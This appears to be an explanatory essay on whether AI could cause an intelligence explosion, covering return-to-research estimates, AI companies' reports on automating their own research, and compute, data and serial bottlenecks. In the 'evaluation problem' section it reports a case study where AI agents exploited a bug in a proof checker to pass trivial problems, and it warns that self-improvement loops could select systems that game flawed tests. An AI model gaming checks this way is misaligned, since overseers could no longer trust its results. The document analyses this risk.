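Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence is social, and that the picture of one enormous mind improving itself is therefore "almost certainly wrong". They write that each earlier intelligence explosion came from a new kind of group. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing made institutions possible. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand the accounts' role in the economy, so the system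 was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

Evans and his colleagues find a similar pattern inside AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, produce something like a debate between several points of view. The researchers studied models including DeepSeek-R1 and found that this "society of thought" accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. They tested the connection by strengthening the debate pattern. The pattern grows even when developers reward a model only for correct answers. Evans and his colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with a far larger number of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

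This objection counts against a lone superintelligence much more than against superintelligence in general. A society of AI agents could improve its own members and methods, and Chalmers's argument would apply to the society as a whole. The evidence from reasoning models also blurs the distinction between a society and a lone system, because the society in that case exists within a single model that one company owns and can copy. Evans and colleagues say that people will remain part of these groups, which is a reason to expect slower change, since a group that waits for human decisions can move only as fast as people make them. But companies may not keep people in that position, because removing them would save time.

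### DeepMind's pathways and obstacles

*From AGI to ASI* lists agent groups as one of four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could pursue all four at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

| Pathway | How it might reach superintelligence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling** | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Whether greater size brings new abilities or diminishing returns |
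| **New paradigms** | New designs or training methods go beyond today's large networks | When researchers will discover them, and what they will require |
| **Groups of AIs** | Many human-level systems form organisations or markets that outperform any member | How ability grows with the size of the group |
| **Recursive improvement** | AI improves its code, its training data or the way it divides up work | Whether the gains compound or soon taper off |

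An AI can improve recursively without any change to its code. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network on those moves, which made the next search better. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaZero as an example of such loops' tendency to level off. AlphaZero is evidence that a system can far surpass humans, but not that it can keep improving indefinitely.

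The report lists seven possible obstacles. Data may run out, and the demand for money, chips and energy may grow too fast to satisfy. Research may get harder, today's neural networks may be inadequate, and governments may slow development deliberately, perhaps after an accident. The other two obstacles, the "abstraction barrier" and the "evaluation problem", are especially relevant to the step beyond human level.

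Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, proposes that AI may face an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report considers it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems have recently produced large amounts of new mathematics, but the DeepMind team regards this work, so far, mostly as exploration within concepts that people supplied. Even if the barrier is real, large groups of fast human-level systems might still outperform human organisations. The barrier would be a stronger reason to doubt that a single AI could far surpass the best human mind.

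The evaluation problem is how an AI developer recognises an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and many agents began to cheat. Others denounced them, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

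The same thing could happen in a self-improvement loop. An AI that designs its successor needs a test to choose between candidates, and if the test has a flaw, the loop may produce systems that exploit it. People can catch some of these mistakes while the work is at their own level, but beyond that they may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from one that only looks brilliant. The proportionality thesis could then be true of what AI is able to design but fail in practice, because nobody could identify the better design.

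Genewein and colleagues nonetheless think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They are much less certain about how quickly it would go further.

### How to test the step to superintelligence

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on the proportionality thesis, an empirical premise that no definition of intelligence can establish but an experiment in principle could. Two AI systems, one measurably better than the other, would each build a successor without human help. Both would have the same data and time, and the same computers so that extra computing power isn't mistaken for better design. If the better system's successor leads the other successor by at least the ratio between the original two, the thesis holds for that step. Repeating the experiment over several generations would show whether the ratio grows, holds steady or shrinks.

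Testing the argument from copies requires a different experiment, in which researchers vary the number of copies working on a problem and measure how much more they accomplish. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws" that would describe this relationship, and for similar laws that would predict from early results where recursive improvement will level off.

Both experiments require a scale that continues beyond human ability, and the DeepMind team says that nobody yet knows how to build a practical one for general intelligence. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much computing power a new system needs to reach it. That amount can keep falling after AI has surpassed people. But it measures the efficiency of AI software, and a system that needs less computing power is not necessarily more intelligent.

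## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to sustain an explosion?

AI already does a growing share of the work of building better AI, but the effect is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this feedback has a little over half the strength it would need. They think the feedback is growing stronger, and their figures are rough enough that better ones could reverse the result.

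The question is about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. AI companies increase all of these every year, so rapid progress alone is not evidence of it. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee it either, because the research might get harder faster than AI improves.

### When the loop sustains itself

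In the model built on Jones's equation, more efficient software lets the same computers run more artificial researchers, while duplicated work and harder problems slow progress. The return to research, r, measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, give the example of one artificial researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computer can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

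| | Progress slows | Progress stays steady | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers needed for the first three doublings** | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| **Months each doubling takes** | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| **Return to research (r)** | 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |

Research gets harder in all three columns. In the last column, it gets only 50% harder with each doubling, while the number of researchers doubles, so each round is shorter than the one before. The rounds add up to eight months, at which point the curve reaches a finite-time singularity.

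In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by:

2^(1/r) / 2

This number is below 1 whenever r is above 1, and the growth exponent p is then above 1 too. The formula leaves out duplicated work, which would make the rounds shorten or lengthen more gradually but would keep the dividing line at r = 1.

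Progress can be fast even below that line. Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling after that takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson think that may be roughly as fast as the best AI improves now with the help of extra chips and money. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. The fifth takes less than five days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three months.

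### Estimates of the return

We can estimate r before AI research is automated, because human researchers already improve software. If efficiency in a field doubled three times while total research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| **Computer chess** | 0.8 |
| **Linear programming (dividing limited resources in the best way)** | 1.1 |
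| **Image recognition** | 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 |
| **Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data it needs** | 1.6 |
| **Boolean satisfiability (testing whether logical conditions can all hold)** | 3.5 |
| **Algorithms of all kinds** | about 4 |
| **AI chips, for comparison** | about 5 |

The estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds is especially crude. It divides the typical algorithm's annual efficiency gain, 28 per cent, by the annual growth in American computing employment and degrees, about 7 per cent. Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, but even its range includes values below 1. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the return for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

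Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high because better training combines with other gains, such as better tools around a model, and up to twice as high again because efficiency figures miss entirely new abilities. That gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. But researchers achieved the historical gains with a growing number of computers for their experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen with a fixed number, so Eth and Davidson cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

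Suppose the first doubling takes one month. At the low end of that range, where r is 0.5, each later doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the software is eight times better after seven months and the next doubling takes until month fifteen. At the high end, where r is 2, all the doublings there could ever be fit into three and a half months. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely". That is fair as their own opinion, but someone else could reasonably bet against an explosion based on the same data.

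Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more critical of this line of work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they find some evidence for a return above 1 but consider it highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. They want companies to run experiments. One reader doubted that experiments were the right approach either, and suggested studying whether AI is overcoming the weaknesses that keep it from doing real research, such as its need for enormous amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job.

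The return to research also doesn't determine how far an explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a simulation many times with different values for three unknowns: the return to research, the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of software. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

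These percentages depend on guesses. The estimate of the limits of software came from interviewing people about possible gains and having others review the results. When a reader objected in the online discussion, the paper's team conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### The 15 per cent threshold

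When research is fully automated, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort, so only r matters. At present, people and experiments supply much of that effort, so doubling efficiency less than doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by tracing two further steps in the loop, from better software to more capable AI and from more capable AI to more research.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different ones. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

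Acceleration sustains itself if:

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The 6.5 is an estimate from comparing models of different sizes. It implies that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). Cunningham and his co-authors assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount.

For r, they take an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. The companies' research staff and their computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold a year. Progress and effort have therefore grown at the same rate, which makes r equal to 1. The condition becomes:

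e > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

To sustain an explosion, one more ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic would be at that threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence about e, so the team worked backwards from a survey. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, together with its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points gives:

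e = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching it over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. The product r × e × 6.5 is 0.56, so each point of progress eventually leads to another 0.56 of a point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. A point that a company gains by buying more chips would eventually grow to about 2.3 points. The effect then dies away, and the next gain needs another outside input, such as more chips.

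Cunningham and his colleagues call the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate", partly because people tend to report how much faster they finish tasks, and labour is only one input to research. They also accept that their model may have the wrong form. The calibration leaves out the feedback loop through revenue, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computers, which improve AI further.

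The threshold depends heavily on r. Published estimates of yearly gains in software efficiency range from about 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training in the largest models, to tenfold for all improvements together. With research effort still tripling each year, the lower figure gives an r of 0.8 and a threshold of 18 per cent. The higher one gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of only 7 per cent, which a fourfold gain in productivity would already exceed. There are two reasons to doubt that this means the explosion has begun. First, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the calibration assumes, which would make r lower. Second, if the true gain in productivity is twofold instead of fourfold, e is only about 4 per cent, below all of these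 thresholds.

The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the last four would have added about 17 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows how the gain was distributed. The team says the effect of each point has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

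### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps with real AI research comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates its research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

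Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem for itself, then develop, test and deploy the solution.

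The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude models therefore judged Claude's contribution, using Anthropic's own records. Outsiders may be able to check more of this later, because the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

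Even if the 26 per cent is exactly right, it is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If people no longer had to spend any time on the work Claude leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would speed it up further, but the index doesn't measure by how much. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

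Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code is code that has passed review and joined the company's main software. The eightfold rise in code, the fourfold gain that staff perceived and the absence of a sustained doubling in overall progress can all be true, because code is only one part of research.

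The underlying principle, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as quickly as Claude produces it, so review has become the bottleneck.

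Productivity surveys are also limited by how badly people judge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues report that respondents to METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. METR had earlier tested such impressions in a randomised trial of experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may well still overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

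METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses a risk report Anthropic issued in February, raises the same concern about staff surveys. It also criticises the report's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. The calibration supports METR on this point, because the 15 per cent threshold does not require AI to do the research without people.

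In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. A system that needs help that often can still save a good deal of time, but how much depends on how long each intervention takes.

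A randomised experiment inside an AI company would be far better evidence than any of this. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and measuring how much each team achieves. They admit this would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. That would be another survey of opinion, but at least it would be about the quantity that matters.

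### Faster at which tasks?

An independent test found a weakness that the companies' figures may leave out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

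Two papers are a very small sample, people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, and newer models have appeared since. But the result fits a pattern in the rest of the evidence, which is that AI systems do better when the right answer is known in advance. *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives an AI the code and data of a published paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues instead had to produce something that an expert would accept as a contribution.

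AI improves fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check, because developers can train it on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Some AI research is like this. For example, researchers can test within minutes whether a program that runs a model has become faster. But they may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new design for large models is any good. According to the companies' own reports, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, AI models now generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. The same models often fail at complicated debugging.

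The loop could therefore accelerate in one part of AI research and stall because of another. Suppose a training run consists of two necessary processes that cost 50 million dollars each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 million to 55 million dollars. If AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, the total is still just over 50 million. To people inside the company, the early months would look like the start of an explosion, but the total cost could never fall by more than half. Cunningham and his colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". One can also occur when there is little room left for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

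They also separate *narrow* abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from the *broad* abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. AI could keep getting better at making AI software efficient, and progress on its own benchmarks would accelerate, while its ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract improved no faster than before. Those broad abilities may depend on data that more efficient software can't supply. The team expects a narrow acceleration to come first. It would probably extend to mathematics, programming and some computational chemistry, where a computer can check much of the work.

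There is already a large gap between AI's test scores and its effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is surely partly because firms take time to adopt new tools, so the survey isn't a clean measure of what AI can do. But it does mean that the acceleration inside AI companies, whatever its size, had not yet reached most other firms.

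Whether a narrow acceleration would stay narrow is much less certain. Judgement about which experiments are worth running is the usual example of a skill that AI can't learn from quick checks, but Anthropic reports progress even there. When it compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. These are again the company's own figures, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. A narrow system might also make a discovery that applies generally. If an AI that was good only at optimisation found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they worked, its successors could pick up many of the skills it lacked.

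## Could a shortage of computing power, data or time stop it?

Suppose a research project takes ten months: eight months of thinking and coding, and two of waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish the project in two months. Research would go five times as fast, and no further gain in intelligence would make it any faster. If a share s of the time can't shrink and the rest goes N times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

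1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is one fifth, thinking ten times as fast makes research 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast.

The limit of five holds only if thought and experiments are *complements*, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is little use without more of the other. If they are *substitutes*, extra thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might predict which half of the experiments would fail and skip them. The waiting would then fall to one month, and the speed-up would rise to ten.

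Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Above 1, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. Between zero and 1, there is a ceiling on what adding only one input can achieve, but it may be very high. At a σ of about 0.83, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve about 30 times as fast. If thought and computing power count equally at the start, the ceiling is only 2 times the original speed at a σ of 0.5, but 512 times at 0.9. Knowing that a bottleneck exists is therefore of little use without measuring how much it limits progress.

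### Can thought replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* By their analysis, if σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only that the return to research, r, is above 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion alone. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

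Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what AI companies bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If computers can replace researchers, a company should buy many more computers per researcher when salaries rise relative to the price of computation. They tested this first by treating computing power itself as the input to research, and then by using the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models that its computing power would allow.

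| Data used | σ with computing power as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| **All 27 observations** | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| **2020 onwards** | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| **DeepMind only** | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| **Another way of pricing computation** | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first column mostly suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes, and the second that they are strong complements. (A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Both results come from the same purchases. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that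 measure, companies spent a growing share on the input whose relative price was rising, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

Neither answer is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over the decade could distort both estimates. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year, so the second column estimates the effect of an input that never varies in the data. Although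 Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as agreeing with the main results, the 0.89 in the first column is slightly on the side of complements.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the case between the two, where σ is exactly 1. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Adding AI researchers without adding computers would then give only a third of the usual return, so r would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates of r is above 3.

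They propose three kinds of experiment to replace this guesswork. A company could give researchers computing budgets of random sizes and compare how much they discover. It could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. And it could change the training data while keeping the algorithm the same, to measure how much of the supposed progress in software comes from better data. The second test is the hardest to arrange, because only a few companies can afford a training run at the largest scale.

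### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers short of computing power could run smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, the same computers can test a thousand times as many ideas. But some of the most valuable ideas look unremarkable in small runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, which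 underlies today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

Gundlach's team found the missing progress when it trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an early kind of Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Balancing model size and training data better adds a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. Counted in doublings, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress the team could reconstruct.

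The extrapolation is very long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. Their total gain of 3,360 times falls short of 22,000, and the study ends before reasoning models appeared. But even a rough version of the result matters for estimates of the return to research, because if part of the measured progress in algorithms came from growing computing budgets, AI working on fixed computers could not count on repeating that part. Cunningham and colleagues report the study's rates as 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled every year and efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, r would be about 0.37, much too low for an explosion.

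Cunningham's team illustrates what could happen if computing power stopped growing. In their extreme case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computers. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles the AI's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers might then discover a better method that their company could not use until it had more chips.

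They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that use small training runs well, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how much progress this would bring. A limit on computing power would probably slow the loop at first, but the historical record can't show that the loop would stop.

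### Would data run out?

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Companies have filtered their training text more carefully and spent heavily on the examples and exercises they use after the first stage of training. They seem able to gain from better filtering of existing text only once, but AI could help produce more exercises. A comparison cited by Gundlach's team is evidence against Millidge's view. It found that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain.

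AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in much of the work of making AI software more efficient. But computation alone cannot show how patients will react to a new drug or whether employees will follow a new manager. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to certain fields than to prevent it. The main exception is research on large models, where the missing data are the results of training runs, which more computing power would supply.

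### Work that has to happen in order

More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they do much less to speed up an experiment in which each step needs the result of the last. This is one reason Ord's generation time has a minimum. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual growth models leave out this problem, because in those models enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests.

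Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research a company can usefully do at once. The limit comes partly from coordination, since a million AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of one model can share notes and start with the same knowledge, so replacing people with AI might raise the limit sharply but wouldn't remove it. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable.

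He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related experiment that METR published in July 2026. An agent found cheap improvements to NanoGPT's training at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour had cost about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results show that a company can't assume that doubling its spending on research by AI agents will double its discoveries. But they come from a single run, and they don't show whether the agent lacked good ideas or only the ability to use more computation.

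Human judgement may be another serial step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a long list of decisions, a fixed share of which are novel, meaning that the AI can't infer what its user wants. A person has to specify those decisions, check the results, correct mistakes and divide up the work, and each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task. In one of Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort. Small error rates also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

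The simulation's results follow from Liang's assumptions and don't test them. The model assumes that people set the goals and that the AI doesn't learn during a task. Liang excludes autonomous AI from the model and says that learning on the job is the most likely way for its conclusion to fail. The model usefully describes a company whose staff direct AI agents, but it can't show that an AI able to do all the research would face the same limit.

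Liang's argument about insight applies more widely. If nobody can think of the tenth idea before understanding the ninth, a million researchers working in parallel can't skip the ninth, but they could reach it sooner by thinking faster. The experiments between ideas would take less time only if the methods or the chips improved. Forethought points out that better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the wait between ideas could get shorter. But Whitfill and Wu caution that if companies use the savings to train better models, each experiment at that level needs more computing power too, and the number they can run stays the same.

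### The weakest link

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In his *weak-links* argument, the tasks that remain slow limit growth, however quickly AI does the others. As AI labour becomes abundant, each further addition raises output by less. Jones and a co-author call this "endogenous dampening", according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

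In the ten-month project, doubling the speed of thought at the start makes research 67 per cent faster. Once thought is ten times as fast, another doubling makes research only 17 per cent faster, and at a hundred times as fast, only 2 per cent. A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate at first can therefore weaken as thought gets faster.

The slow part of a project can shrink. If AI learned to do half of the remaining slow work instantly, the limit on the project's speedup would rise from fivefold to tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better AI also reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Whether an explosion happens in the model depends partly on how quickly that share shrinks. The model leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection about a fixed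 supply of computers. The human share may well shrink for some tasks, such as choosing which problem to study, but an experiment that takes a month would still take a month if AI ran it.

### When AI pays for more computers

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of computers, but AI companies can use their earnings to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software, chips and other technology, and advances in one field help research in the others. In the economic loop, the extra output pays for more computers and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

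Cunningham's team estimated that the software loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In their fuller model the loops' strengths add together, so the economic loops, whose contribution nobody has measured, would have to add a little over 0.44 for the combined loops to sustain themselves.

In the working paper's model, growth becomes explosive once AI takes over just 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much less. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

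These thresholds are low mainly because σ equals 1 in the model, which lets plentiful AI work make up for scarce human work. Jones rejects this assumption. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might need many decades to reach explosive growth. They make a good case that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one, though their 13 per cent should not be read as a forecast.

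The economic loop is already running in AI companies, although investors' money still pays for much of it. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. That growth depends on chip factories, power stations and public consent as well as on demand. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that over three years developers have cancelled projects worth 85 billion dollars. Governments could also deliberately slow the growth.

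Capital sets a more general limit. If spending on AI computing started at 1 per cent of world output and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed world output in just over five years. Spending would have to slow long before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Investors could also lose confidence sooner, which would break the loop while the technology was still improving.

### Which shortages could prevent an explosion?

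A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most serious threat to a software explosion. If thought can't replace experiments and the number of computers stays fixed, the acceleration must eventually stop. But AI could still improve a lot before then. A σ of 0.83 allows a 30-fold speed-up, which would fit ten years of software progress at the old pace into four months.

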